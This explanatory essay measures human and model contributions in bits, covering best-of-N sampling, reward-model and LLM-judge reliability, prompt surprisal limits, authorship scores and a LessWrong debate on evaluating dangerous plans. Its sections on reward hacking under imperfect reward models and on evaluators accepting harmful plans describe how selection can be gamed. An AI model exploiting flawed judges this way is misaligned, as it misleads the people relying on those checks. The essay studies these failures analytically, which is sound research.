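The crossover n*, in bits, is 0.72 times the square of the difference in mean scores divided by the difference in standard deviations. Suppose right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25. The ratio is 4, so the crossover comes at about 11.5 bits, or 3,000 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.35, it would come at about 60 samples. A slightly wider spread in the wrong answers' scores can therefore make a previously safe number of samples harmful.

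In the same analysis, a heavy tail of scores does no harm if it belongs to the right answers. If scores have a maximum that both right and wrong answers can approach, the group whose best score approaches it faster wins. Even when the right answers win, an imperfect judge can improve much more slowly than a perfect one. The failure rate falls exponentially with n for a perfect judge, but only roughly as a power of n for an imperfect judge with normally distributed scores.

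Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, scored by leading reward models. In 70.76 per cent of cases, right answers scored higher on average but wrong answers' scores varied more, which is the condition for reward hacking. Yet average accuracy kept rising for the four reward models with full results in the paper's appendix. With one of them, it rose from 33.5 per cent at 32 samples to 39.5 per cent at 8,192. The theory describes only the eventual outcome, which for many problems must take more than 8,192 samples to appear.

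On the problems where accuracy fell, it dropped from 15.7 to 4.9 per cent with the same reward model. Yano and colleagues reduced this loss by estimating n* from the scores alone and stopping at that number of samples. Their method fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the right answers. It raised accuracy on those problems from 4.9 to 8.6 per cent and used 28 per cent fewer samples, while average accuracy across all the problems barely changed.

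### Picking the most common answer

Another way to choose without knowing the right answer is to take the model's most frequent answer. Brown and colleagues found that both this method and reward models stopped improving much after several hundred samples, while coverage kept rising.

Bay and Yearick explain the limit on voting with what they call the modal ceiling. With enough samples, the vote always goes to the model's most common answer, so the vote's accuracy can't exceed the share of problems for which that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. A vote among thousands of samples is then almost always wrong, although nearly every set of samples includes the right answer. If no wrong answer came up more than 5 per cent of the time, the same vote would almost always be right.

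Two existing datasets show the gap between coverage and voting. On grade-school maths problems, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 100 per cent coverage with 10,000 samples, but voting levelled off at 87 per cent. On harder problems, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 88 per cent coverage with 256 samples, while voting levelled off at 45 per cent after about 64. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are out of date, but the limit on voting follows from probability and applies to any model.

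The modal ceiling applies only to the imperfect judge's curve, and it is that curve's exact limit only when the judge picks the most frequent answer. A reward model can score above or below the ceiling, depending on how it ranks the answers. A person choosing from a menu can pick an answer that appears only once.

Bay and Yearick also derive a "correlation ceiling", which limits none of the three curves. It concerns how precisely repeated samples measure a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. If r is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, n attempts are worth

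n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent observations, which can never exceed 1/r. In the data from Brown and colleagues, r was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 attempts at each problem were worth only about two. The attempts were independent once the problem was fixed. They were correlated across the benchmark because some problems are much harder than others, and repeating an easy problem reveals little about the hard ones. Someone measuring a model should therefore add more problems, but someone looking for a solution to one problem can still benefit from more samples.

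### Judges that look accurate

A judge whose scores agree well with true quality across many prompts can still be bad at choosing among the answers to a single prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the answer it scored highest achieved only 21.0 per cent of a perfect judge's improvement over a random pick. It chose the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

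Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the reference scores. Some prompts get better answers than others from every model, but knowing which ones doesn't help anyone choose between four answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of answer pairs tied. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, choosing among them at random yields 0.74 on average instead of 0.90.

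On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking the judge to compare the two directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. But in a stricter test with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately, so direct comparison isn't a reliable remedy.

Landesberg then tested five judges on about 500 prompts. The results fit Zhang and He's simple rule surprisingly well, since the share of the possible improvement that each judge achieved was close to its correlation within prompts:

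| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, and the answers came from several models and system prompts. A pilot in which one model wrote all the options, as in most menus, gave a more extreme result. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved only 2.2 per cent of the possible improvement. That figure could easily be far off because the pilot used only 24 prompts, but it makes sense that several answers from one model would be harder to tell apart.

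### One person's taste

Zhang and He studied whether an AI judge could pick the sample that a particular user would like best. For each of five tasks, such as writing headlines or product reviews, they chose 20 or 30 users with long writing histories. A model that could see examples of the user's writing produced up to 30 candidates. They scored the candidates with ROUGE, which measures how much of a text's wording overlaps with what the user had written, so a user's taste here mostly means their writing style.

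A judge trained on everyone's data was often little better than chance. For one set of headlines, choosing the judge's top-rated candidate out of 30 reduced the score from 0.376 to 0.316. Training a separate judge for each user raised the average correlation, but some of these gave nearly every candidate the same score. A general language model that compared candidates using a description of the user agreed with the true order 49.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

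To predict how each judge would perform, Zhang and He extended their rule to include both kinds of failure. They replaced its single correlation with

(1 − a) × [(1 − b) × r₊ − b × |r₋|]

Here a is the share of users for whom the judge has almost no correlation with quality, and b is the share of requests on which its correlation is negative. The average correlation is r₋ on those requests and r₊ on the others.

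For headlines, the ordinary personal judges had a = 0.20, b = 0.33, r₊ = 0.273 and r₋ = −0.202. The formula predicts that they should achieve about 9 per cent of a perfect judge's improvement, and they achieved about 10 per cent with 30 candidates. Zhang and He's improved judges learn to predict their own uncertainty, which reduces the influence of confusing examples during training. The formula predicts about 47 per cent for these judges, and they achieved about 50 per cent.

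Across 15 combinations of task and judge, the predicted curves differed from the observed ones by 2.9 per cent on average and by 8.8 per cent at worst. These percentages make the errors look small because they are relative to the whole score, most of which would be there without any selection. The scale of each curve also came from a perfect judge's results on the same task. Still, the formula correctly identifies which judges benefit from more samples.

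### Deciding when to stop

The value of drawing more samples depends on how good the best one already is. If the best so far is at quantile u, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, give the expected improvement from N more as

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

Suppose a customer has seen some lamps and could ask for four more. If his favourite so far is at the median, he can expect to move up 31 percentile points. If it is at the 80th percentile, he can expect 6.6 points, and at the 95th only 0.5. But he doesn't know the percentile and has to estimate it from the lamps he has seen.

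Jacobson and colleagues turned this into a procedure that draws one batch of samples, estimates how much another would help, and then either stops or chooses the size of a second and final batch. In simulations with 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompts, the procedure needed 10.1 per cent fewer samples than best-of-40 to reach the same average rank. If it had known the exact distribution of scores, the reduction would have been 25.0 per cent.

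Drawing samples one at a time and stopping at the first good enough one could nearly halve the number needed. The best of 40 samples falls, on average, at quantile 40/41. Accepting the first sample in the top 2/41 gives the same average after an expected 20.5 samples, 48.75 per cent fewer. But each sample can then be drawn only after the previous one has been judged. When Jacobson and colleagues penalized waiting time, their two-batch method saved between nothing and 28 per cent at the same quality, depending on how heavily waiting was penalized and how much longer large batches took.

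### What a person gains from a menu

For a person choosing from k options, log2 k measures how selective the pick can be. The improvement also depends on how much the options vary and how well the person can judge them. With normally distributed quality, and a judge who is equally reliable throughout the range:

average improvement = correlation × standard deviation × average maximum of k standard normal draws

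In the lamp example, where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a customer who judges the lamps perfectly gains 10.3 points by choosing from four. If his first impressions correlate at only 0.27 with how much he will like a lamp at home, he gains 2.8 points. Even choosing from 1,000 lamps, he would then gain only about 8.7 points, so his 10-bit pick would improve the result less than a perfect judge's 2-bit pick.

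People may have an advantage over AI judges when the aim is to satisfy their own taste, since they don't have to infer it from old examples. These studies didn't test that, and a customer choosing a lamp from pictures can still misjudge how it will look in a room. If his first impressions vary most for the lamps he overrates, increasing the number of options, k, can leave him with a worse lamp even though log2 k rises.

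## How should the information in a prompt or objective be counted?

Before the customer saw any lamps, he wrote the specification that guided the generator's search. Counting only his pick leaves out the specification, which may have had more influence on which lamp he took home. We can measure the specification in bits too if we treat it as a selection from all the prompts he might have written.

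The number of bits in a prompt is then its surprisal. If one customer in 500 sends the shop a particular request, that request carries log2 500, or 8.97 bits.

### The most a prompt can do

Let x be the prompt and y the output. Suppose we draw x at random, in proportion to how often customers write it, and run the generator on it to get y.

1. The probability of getting y this way, P(y), is a sum over all prompts. Each prompt contributes its own probability times the chance that it leads to y.
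2. One of the terms in that sum is P(x) × P(y given x). No term is negative, so P(y) is at least as large as this one.
3. Dividing both sides by P(x) gives the limit:

P(y given x) ≤ P(y) / P(x)

A prompt therefore can't raise an output's probability by more bits than its surprisal. If one customer in 500 sends a particular request, that request can make a given lamp at most 500 times as likely as it is across all customers' requests. The same proof works if y is a set of outputs, such as all the lamps the customer would love.

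This is the log2 k argument again. Someone who picks blindly from a menu of k lamps makes the same choice as the customer one time in k, so blind picking produces any given result at least 1/k as often as his picking does. With prompts, a random draw matches his with probability P(x) instead of 1/k. Unlike k, P(x) has to be estimated, because nobody has a list of the prompts he might have written. The estimate also depends on who makes it. A shop that has already had ten requests for brass from the same customer would give an eleventh a high probability.

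Many prompts raise an output's probability by much less than the limit allows. If half of all requests would have led to the same lamp just as reliably, his request can at most double the lamp's probability, however unusual its wording. Some of a prompt's surprisal can also come from wording that doesn't affect the output. Suppose his exact prompt has a surprisal of 15 bits, but he could have phrased the request in 64 equally likely ways, all with the same effect on the generator. Then 6 of the 15 bits only specify the phrasing, and the prompt can raise an output's probability by at most 9 bits.

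We can add prompt bits to selection bits if we track the same target through both steps. Suppose the shop's customers send 1,024 different specifications equally often, and each leads the generator to a different set of 16 designs. The target is the lamp our customer would like best among the 16 that meet his own specification.

| Step | Chance of the target | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Blind draw from all designs | 1 in 2^20 | |
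| One lamp made to a random customer's specification | 1 in 2^14 | 6 |
| One lamp made to his specification | 1 in 2^4 | 10 |
| His pick from a menu of four | 1 in 2^2 | 2 |

The total is still 18 bits. The earlier count included these 10 prompt bits in the generator's 16 because it took the specification as given.

### Why the limit can seem to fail

The proof requires P(y) to be an average over prompts. People often use the model's probability of y without a prompt instead, because it is easier to calculate. A prompt can then gain far more bits than its surprisal.

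In the earlier light bulb example, the model wrote a good enough paragraph once in a billion (2^30) attempts without a prompt and half the time with one, a gain of 29 bits. Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's requests asks for bulb instructions, so that the prompt has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The limit still holds, because a model answering the shop's full range of requests writes a good enough paragraph at least once in 2,000 attempts. The prompt raises that rate to one half, a factor of at most 1,000, or about 10 bits. The other 19 bits are the difference between a model writing without a prompt and one answering this shop's requests.

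The gap can be much wider. A request to print the first 1,000 digits of pi in reverse order takes about 50 characters, or roughly 50 bits at the usual rate of about one bit per character of English. A model that has no prompt and doesn't recognise the pattern has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each digit, so the digits have a surprisal of 3,322 bits. Nearly all of the gain comes from arithmetic that the person didn't do.

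We can also let the model write its own prompts and then answer them. P(x) is then the model's probability of writing prompt x, and the limit applies again because the average is over prompts. But this measures how much the person's request differs from what the model would ask, rather than from what other people would ask.

### One illustration, item by item

Gwern's count for his Midjourney illustration included much more than the rounds of picking. He made the picture, a staring eye in a jar, for his website's error page to go with the line "The Great Work goes on". He had rated thousands of images so that Midjourney could adjust its output to his taste, a feature called personalization. He also used a style reference (an existing example for the generator to imitate) and some inpainting (erasing part of a picture and having the generator fill it in again).

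| Contribution | Gwern's figure in bits | Check |
|---|---|---|
| More than 9,000 personalization ratings | under 13 | not an upper bound |
| A style reference, from probably fewer than 1,000 | under 9 | log2 1,000 is 9.97 |
| A prompt of about 40 characters | under 20 | 40 at 1 bit per character |
| 5 to 10 rounds of best-of-four | under 20 | correct if each round builds on the last |
| Inpainting about a ninth of the picture | under 2.1 | 3.17 to name one ninth |
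| A choice between two kinds of upscaling | 1 | correct |
| Total | under 65 | |

The most serious mistake is in the first line. The logarithm of 9,000 is the number of bits needed to pick one of 9,000 things, but Gwern gave 9,000 separate answers. If each answer was a choice between two images, together they could carry up to 9,000 bits.

Most of that information would have been irrelevant to an eye in a jar, so 9,000 would be a poor estimate of what the ratings contributed to this picture. A logarithmic formula can be appropriate when many observations bear on one fixed quantity, such as how much someone likes red. The error then shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so each doubling adds half a bit. By that rule, ignoring a constant, 9,000 ratings provide about 6.6 bits about each independent feature of his taste, or 13 bits for two features and about 330 for fifty.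 The figure of 13 could be too high or too low, and there is no reason to treat it as a maximum.

Gwern could get a better figure by running the same prompt with and without personalization and counting how many pictures he would accept each time. If the acceptance rate rose from one in 200 to one in 20, personalization would have contributed 3.3 bits. He concluded from his own figures that personalization can easily contribute as much as half a prompt. That may well be true, but his conclusion depends on comparing 13 with 20, and the 13 has no sound basis.

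The style reference is a smaller problem. Choosing from 1,000 candidates takes almost 10 bits, while 9 bits corresponds to about 500. Gwern assumed that a style reference works much like personalization, yet he counted the style reference by the number of alternatives and personalization by the number of ratings. Counting alternatives seems better for the style reference, because he only chose the style, which he found on Twitter.

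He assumed that the prompt contained less than half a bit per character because image prompts are very predictable. A catchphrase about alchemy is presumably less predictable than "a happy dog". But he also said that he was leaving out the selection of the quotation, which makes up 22 of the prompt's roughly 40 characters. Excluding those characters would reduce the 20 bits to about 9.

The 20 bits for picking would fall to 5.3 if he had started again each time, because he would then have chosen one image from 40. Abandoned attempts also count, so someone who finishes four promising images and keeps one has supplied up to 2 more bits, even though that choice wouldn't appear in the history of the kept image.

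The total of 65 bits is therefore a rough tally, not an upper limit. Gwern compared it with less than 10 bits for a typical blog illustration, the first image from a prompt of one to three words, and concluded that his picture had about six times as much information. But both numbers are meant as maximums, so their ratio may differ from the ratio of the true amounts.

He also estimated that a perfect model could reach the picture he wanted in fewer than 30 rounds of best-of-four. At 2 bits a round, 65 bits would take 33 rounds, so the estimate holds only if the true total is lower, as he expected. It also requires every menu to divide the pictures he might want into four equally likely groups. In practice, he has to use some of his choices to avoid defects. He estimated that rejecting badly drawn hands takes 0.25 bits, which is correct if about one image in six has them.

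### Measuring the human share of a text

Xie and colleagues turned the surprisal they credit to the human into a percentage of the whole text's surprisal. If I(y) is the text's surprisal under the model without a prompt, and I(y given x) is its surprisal with the prompt, then:

human contribution = [I(y) − I(y given x)] / I(y)

A text with 500 bits of surprisal without the prompt and 200 with it scores 60 per cent, because the prompt removes 300 of the 500 bits. The numerator, 300 bits, is called mutual information, although that term usually refers to an average over all prompts and outputs. Because I(y) is calculated from the model's unprompted text, the prompt limit doesn't apply, and a short prompt can receive credit for more bits than it contains.

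The researchers tested the score on news articles, poems, and the abstracts of papers and patents, with 2,000 of each. Language models produced new versions from four levels of input: the full original to polish, a summary, a title, or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. For news, these inputs averaged 533, 78, 9 and 4 words. Scores fell with each reduction in input in every domain. They also fell when a model wrote a longer text from the same title, or when the researchers made the output more random by raising the temperature.

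Three annotators then judged which example in each of 1,500 pairs contained more human contribution. The majority agreed with the score in 95.93 per cent of pairs. However, Xie and colleagues included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements involved differences below 0.2. The result shows that the score can tell a polished article from one written from a title, but not how well it separates close cases. For pairs as different as these, the length of the input might have worked nearly as well.

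The score doesn't count choices among outputs. Suppose the customer generates four paragraphs from one prompt and chooses the third. The score depends only on the prompt and the chosen paragraph, so it is the same as if the third paragraph had been the only one generated. Even if we added the choice to the numerator, its 2 bits out of 500 would raise the score by only 0.4 percentage points.

Editing by hand can lower the score. If the customer replaces a dull sentence with one that neither the model nor the prompt would have predicted, the new sentence adds about as much to I(y given x) as to I(y). The fraction explained by the prompt falls, so the measure credits the AI with the customer's words. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting and editing AI-generated material may be a significant creative contribution, and limit their claim to the information in the input.

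They also have a version for when the prompt is unknown. Any text could have come from a prompt that contained it and asked the model to repeat it, which would make the human contribution almost 100 per cent, so this version estimates the minimum contribution. It assumes that a suitable prompt would lower the text's average surprisal to a typical level for the model, which they put at 0.55 nats per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A text that averages 2.2 nats without a prompt then scores 75 per cent, and one that averages less than 0.55 scores below zero. The results matched the annotators' judgements on 92.87 per cent of the same pairs. An edit that makes a text less predictable can raise the score, but anything else that makes the text equally unpredictable raises it by the same amount.

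A more basic objection is that information in a prompt may not come from the person who sent it. In Xie and colleagues' dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries that stood in for human input. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) found that articles scored an average of 85 per cent human when the evaluator had the full prompt, but the same articles averaged 15 per cent when it had only what the user had typed. The study also describes an attack that raised scores by 13 to 27 points in ordinary generation. Xie and colleagues had tried two other attacks, one of which added "Always choose words you rarely use" to the prompt, and found little or no effect.

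*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* also proves that if a machine could have written the recorded prompt, any estimate based only on the transcript must, in the worst case, be wrong by at least half the contribution in question. Suppose the prompt accounts for 80 per cent of a text. The customer's share is 80 per cent if he wrote the prompt, but may be close to zero if he had another AI write it. The transcript is the same in both cases, so the estimate must be too. An estimate of 40 per cent minimizes the larger of the two possible errors, at 40 percentage points.

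Treating the prompt as a selection helps us count the bits a person supplies by pasting text, provided we know how he got the text. A 500-character product description has a surprisal of about 500 bits as English. If he chose it from the 16 descriptions in a catalogue, he supplied at most 4 bits, and whoever wrote the catalogue supplied the rest.

### Decisions per word

Kreminski (2025), in *Endless Forms Most Similar*, describes writing as a series of decisions, with roughly 1,500 or more behind a 1,500-word piece. Grammar forces some of the words, but the writer also has to settle characters, arguments, tone and the order of events. Before language models, a writer could hardly lengthen a piece without making more decisions. Now a one-sentence request can produce a complete story, very little of which reflects the writer's intentions. Kreminski calls this the "dearth of the author".

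At roughly 1 bit per character, a 1,500-word story of about 9,000 characters has 9,000 bits of surprisal. Kreminski's example prompt, "write me a story about a cat pirate", has 35 characters, or about 35 bits, so under the prompt limit it can supply at most about 0.4 per cent of the story's surprisal. The rest has to be determined by the model's training, which is the same for every user, and the random numbers used in sampling. Kreminski uses this to explain why people who send similar short prompts get similar stories.

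A writer can regain some decisions by choosing among outputs, and the number depends on how much of the text each choice covers. The table shows the most information a writer could add to a 1,500-word story by choosing from four options for each piece.

| Unit of choice | Number of picks | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story | 1 | 2 |
| Paragraphs of 100 words | 15 | 30 |
| Sentences of 15 words | 100 | 200 |
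| Single words | 1,500 | 3,000 |

A writer who chose every sentence could therefore contribute several times as much by choosing as by writing the prompt. Readers couldn't tell this from the story's length. Kreminski makes the same point with a collage of the images an artist generated on the way to a final one. The images are all about the same size, but the last reflects far more of the artist's choices than the first.

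Bits per word is still an imperfect measure of intention. A writer may want a plain, predictable paragraph and be right to accept the first draft. Kreminski defines intent broadly enough to include whatever leads an artist to accept a work as fit to show an audience. A writer who rejects stories until one is acceptable supplies bits without adding any words, as with the lamps.

Kreminski recommends tools that draw out more of what the user wants, for example by asking what breed the cat pirates are and what they stand for. If the user chooses among eight equally likely breeds and four equally likely themes, the answers supply 5 bits in total. Adding random keywords to the prompt would also make the stories more varied, but it would reduce the user's share of the information.

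### Short objectives and small targets

An objective's length doesn't determine the size of the target it defines, even though longer texts usually have a higher surprisal. Suppose one lamp design in 16 is brass. Asking for a brass lamp rules out 15/16 of the designs, which is 4 bits. Asking for one that isn't brass takes slightly more words but rules out only 1/16 of the designs, which is about 0.09 bits. A ten-page brief describing only features that every lamp has would rule out nothing, which is 0 bits.

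Tests provide more extreme examples. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns any file into a string of bits that looks random. "Find a file whose hash begins with 40 zeros" is a short instruction, and any computer can check the answer at once, but only about one file in a trillion passes. Changing 40 to 80 leaves the instruction the same length and makes passing files about a trillion times rarer still.

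This doesn't break the prompt limit. Suppose one request in a million asks for 40 zeros, which is a surprisal of 20 bits, and the generator always succeeds. Such files then appear at least once in a million requests, so the instruction raises their probability by at most 20 bits. The other 20 bits are the difference between drawing files blindly and using a generator that can carry out such requests. If the generator fails, as it might with 80 zeros, the objective still defines a tiny target, but the request doesn't bring the outcome any closer to it.

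*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) measures a prompt by comparing how hard it is for the same model to produce the result with and without it. The model without the prompt may think for longer to compensate, but the extra thinking counts toward the difficulty. The paper rejects length as a measure because a short hint can be decisive, while a long prompt can be irrelevant or harmful.

Counting time matters because a hint can save work without changing what is possible. Suppose the prompt includes a file with 40 zeros that someone has already found. A model with unlimited time would find one anyway, so if we ignored time, the hint would count for zero bits. If we count time, the hint saves about a trillion attempts, or 40 bits if each doubling of the work counts as one bit. A hint that the file is fairly small might count for almost zero bits, even if it took a page to explain.

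Some objectives are short because they refer to something longer. "Meet the national safety standard" is five words, but the standard may run to a hundred pages, and the people who wrote it made most of the decisions about which lamps pass. The customer only chose that standard over others he might have named, and that choice may supply less than a bit if nearly everyone asks for the same one.

A test can also replace a long series of picks. The shop could write one test for its lamp instructions, run it automatically on a million drafts and keep the best result. This selection can be worth up to 20 bits compared with a single draft, because k is a million. But if one shop in 32 would have written the same test, using it instead of a random shop's test raises the probability of any result by at most a factor of 32, or 5 bits.

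## What does comparing the human's bits with the AI's bits show?

In the original lamp example, the generator's search supplied 16 bits and the customer's choice supplied at most 2. The arithmetic shows that choosing from a short list can't make up for a generator that almost never proposes anything acceptable. People conclude from such figures that the customer had little control, deserves little credit or hardly mattered, but each of these conclusions needs a further premise.

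### A pick can't rescue a poor generator

By the factor-k inequality, if a generator proposes an acceptable option with probability p, someone who picks from k independent draws gets one with probability at most kp. If the generator had shown the customer four random designs instead of searching, only about one menu in 16,384 would have included any of the 16 designs that best satisfy his specification. To find one without the generator's search, he would have to look at 65,536 designs on average, or about 180 hours' worth at ten seconds each.

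| Chance that one draw is acceptable | Chance with a perfect pick from four | Draws needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 84% | 5 |
| 10% | 34% | 22 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 230 |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 23,025 |

Picking from four options helps most when the probability p that a single draw succeeds is 37 per cent, where it raises the chance of success by 47 percentage points. Anyone who relies on human choice to keep an AI's plans acceptable therefore needs to know p, which can't be inferred from the 2 bits that the choice supplies.

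Instead of drawing more options, a person can improve the generator. In *Selection has a quality ceiling*, John Wentworth similarly presents training people as the alternative to recruiting skilled ones. Suppose an acceptable lamp needs ten independent features, and the generator gets each one right half the time. Only one lamp in 1,024 will have all ten, and each additional feature doubles the average number of lamps to search. Teaching the generator the features one at a time takes ten lessons, plus one for each additional feature.

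Wentworth was writing about people, and he assumed that somebody knows how to teach the skills. He thought schools and companies mostly select rather than train because training requires a test of whether it is working, and anyone with such a test can usually use it to select more cheaply. One reader suggested selecting for whatever is hard to teach and training the rest. If three of the ten lamp features can't be taught, a generator that has learned the other seven needs only about eight draws.

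### Seven bits or thirty-three?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether people's judgements can train a generator to produce something it almost never produces now. They were commenting on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which a LessWrong developer posted on the forum in January 2022 under the name Raemon. The background was a worry that most plans powerful enough to solve a very hard problem would be dangerous. Much of the exchange appears in Steinhardt's comment history, *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*.

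Steinhardt didn't see why it mattered whether 1 per cent of plans are good or only 0.00000001 per cent. He argued that if we have a way to tell good plans from bad, we can combine it with an optimizer to find the good ones. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of optimization in the first case and about 33 in the second, which he called "not a clear qualitative difference".

Habryka considered a case where evaluating one plan means thinking about its consequences for ten hours. He calculated that finding a single good plan would take 10^8 evaluations, or about 100,000 years. This is a hundred times too low, because he assumed that 0.00000001 per cent of plans are good, which is one in 10^10. At that rate, or about 33 bits, the search takes 11 million years of evaluating day and night. If 1 per cent of plans are good, it takes about 100 evaluations on average, or half a year of full-time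 work.

Steinhardt replied that evaluators would compare failed plans and move the generator towards the better ones, rather than wait for a complete success. A neural network would learn to imitate their judgements. Evaluators could also mark which part of a plan was bad. His model for this was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. The evaluators only had to say which of two attempts looked more like a backflip, even if neither succeeded.

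Habryka agreed that comparisons would help but doubted that they would supply 33 bits in a reasonable time if each took ten hours. He also doubted that a generator's failures are just random errors in a good method. A Go program that loses 99.999 per cent of its games to an expert program may lack something that selecting among its games would never supply. For some problems, such as reversing a hash function, a solution is easy to recognise but practically impossible to find.

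Steinhardt then narrowed his claim to the large majority of problems that come up in machine learning. He also conceded that 33 bits was far too optimistic, and gave a 50 per cent chance that the number needed lies between 1,000 and 100,000. He thought it unlikely that people could supply 100 bits and then meet a fundamental obstacle.

The time needed depends on how much each comparison narrows the search. If each one halved the remaining possibilities, 33 would be enough, and at ten hours each they would take two months of full-time work. At the same ideal rate, Steinhardt's range of 1,000 to 100,000 bits would take between 5 and 500 years. The backflip's 900 comparisons, which took under an hour, would have taken four and a half years at ten hours each. Comparing failures doesn't help at all with a hash function, because a file whose hash begins with 39 zeros gives no clue about where to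 find one with 40.

A commenter called JBlack raised a different problem, the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose an evaluator accepts every good plan but also accepts one harmful plan in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, 10,000 good plans pass for each harmful one. That ratio reverses if there are 10^10 harmful plans for every good one. An error rate of one in a million provides at most 20 bits of selection, which isn't enough to find good plans with a rarity of 33 bits, however many plans the evaluator examines.

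Steinhardt answered that people can check a plan again or combine several sources of information. If each check accepts one harmful plan in 128, one check supplies 7 bits and two independent checks supply 14. But JBlack pointed out that checks aren't independent. If half of the harmful plans that pass the first check also pass the second, the second adds only 1 bit.

### What reward training has found since

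Later research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its higher-scoring outputs more likely, supports parts of both positions. If the score is all-or-nothing and the model never succeeds, training has no successful output to make more likely. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that the standard methods it tested failed on such a task, though mixing in easier examples helped.

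Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing an exact film quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that already produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time (4.8 bits from certainty) made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5 per cent (7.6 bits) never learned it. The models also differed in size, but training succeeded when the researchers raised the starting probability and failed when they lowered it.

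Graded rewards removed this barrier. When Clay and colleagues gave higher scores to outputs that differed from the quotation by fewer letters, models could learn behaviour that they had almost never produced before. This supports Steinhardt's point about comparing failures. However, a program needs the correct quotation to count the wrong letters. People evaluating plans for an unsolved problem have no known answer to compare them with, so their grades may be much less informative.

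In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) proved that, for a simplified kind of language model, the number of evaluations needed grows in proportion to one over the model's initial chance of success if the evaluator rewards only complete answers. For answers the model has almost no chance of producing, that number can grow exponentially with the answer's length. If the evaluator instead checks the answer after each token, the number grows only in proportion to the length.

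Suppose the customer wants a lamp with one particular combination of the twenty binary features. If he only says "yes" or "no" to whole lamps, a generator trying them in random order needs about 524,000 answers on average. If he says whether each feature is right, it needs at most twenty. Both methods supply the same 20 bits of selection, so we can't tell from the number of bits alone how long a person would take to supply them.

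Reward training often just makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that all the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the base models. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given 256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can enable a model to solve ones it previously couldn't, but that somebody has to supply that sequence before the model can learn anything from rewards on the hardest problems.

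*What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, describes a training run in which a 14-billion-parameter model practised fixing bugs in real software. Only about 5 per cent of its attempts passed any test. Training was stable, but the model didn't learn to fix any new bugs. It had only about 280 problems to practise on, and a single score at the end couldn't show which of roughly ten steps had mattered.

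The kp limit therefore applies to one pick from a fixed generator. Human judgement can exceed it by changing the generator, if evaluators can tell better failures from worse ones with little enough effort.

### Shares of the credit

Percentages calculated from the figures of 16 and 2 are unreliable. For example, suppose again that the generator shows the customer two lamps, the best of all 1,048,576 and a median one. We can measure the average tail rank with and without each party's contribution.

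| Who contributes | How the lamp is chosen | Average tail rank |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | One random design | 1.4 bits |
| Customer only | Better of two random designs | 2.2 bits |
| Generator only | Coin toss between its two lamps | 10.5 bits |
| Both | Better of the generator's two lamps | 20 bits |

Together they add 18.6 bits to what chance would achieve. If we count the customer first, he raises the average from 1.4 to 2.2 bits, which is a gain of 0.7 using unrounded figures. If we count him second, he raises it from 10.5 to 20, a gain of 9.5. His share of the credit is 4 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second, although the lamps and his choice are the same in both.

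Crediting the customer and the generator each with the bits that would be lost without them doesn't work either. Removing the customer loses 9.5 bits and removing the generator loses 17.8, which adds up to 27.3 bits when there are only 18.6 to share. The losses also exceed the total in *shapley values an introductory example*, where three card players hold a joint hand worth 300. Removing each player in turn loses 200, 200 and 100, or 500 in total.

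The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, solves this by averaging each party's contribution over every order in which they could join. The customer gets 5.1 bits, the average of 0.7 and 9.5, and the generator gets 13.4. These add up to the total of 18.5 bits, and the customer's share is 28 per cent.

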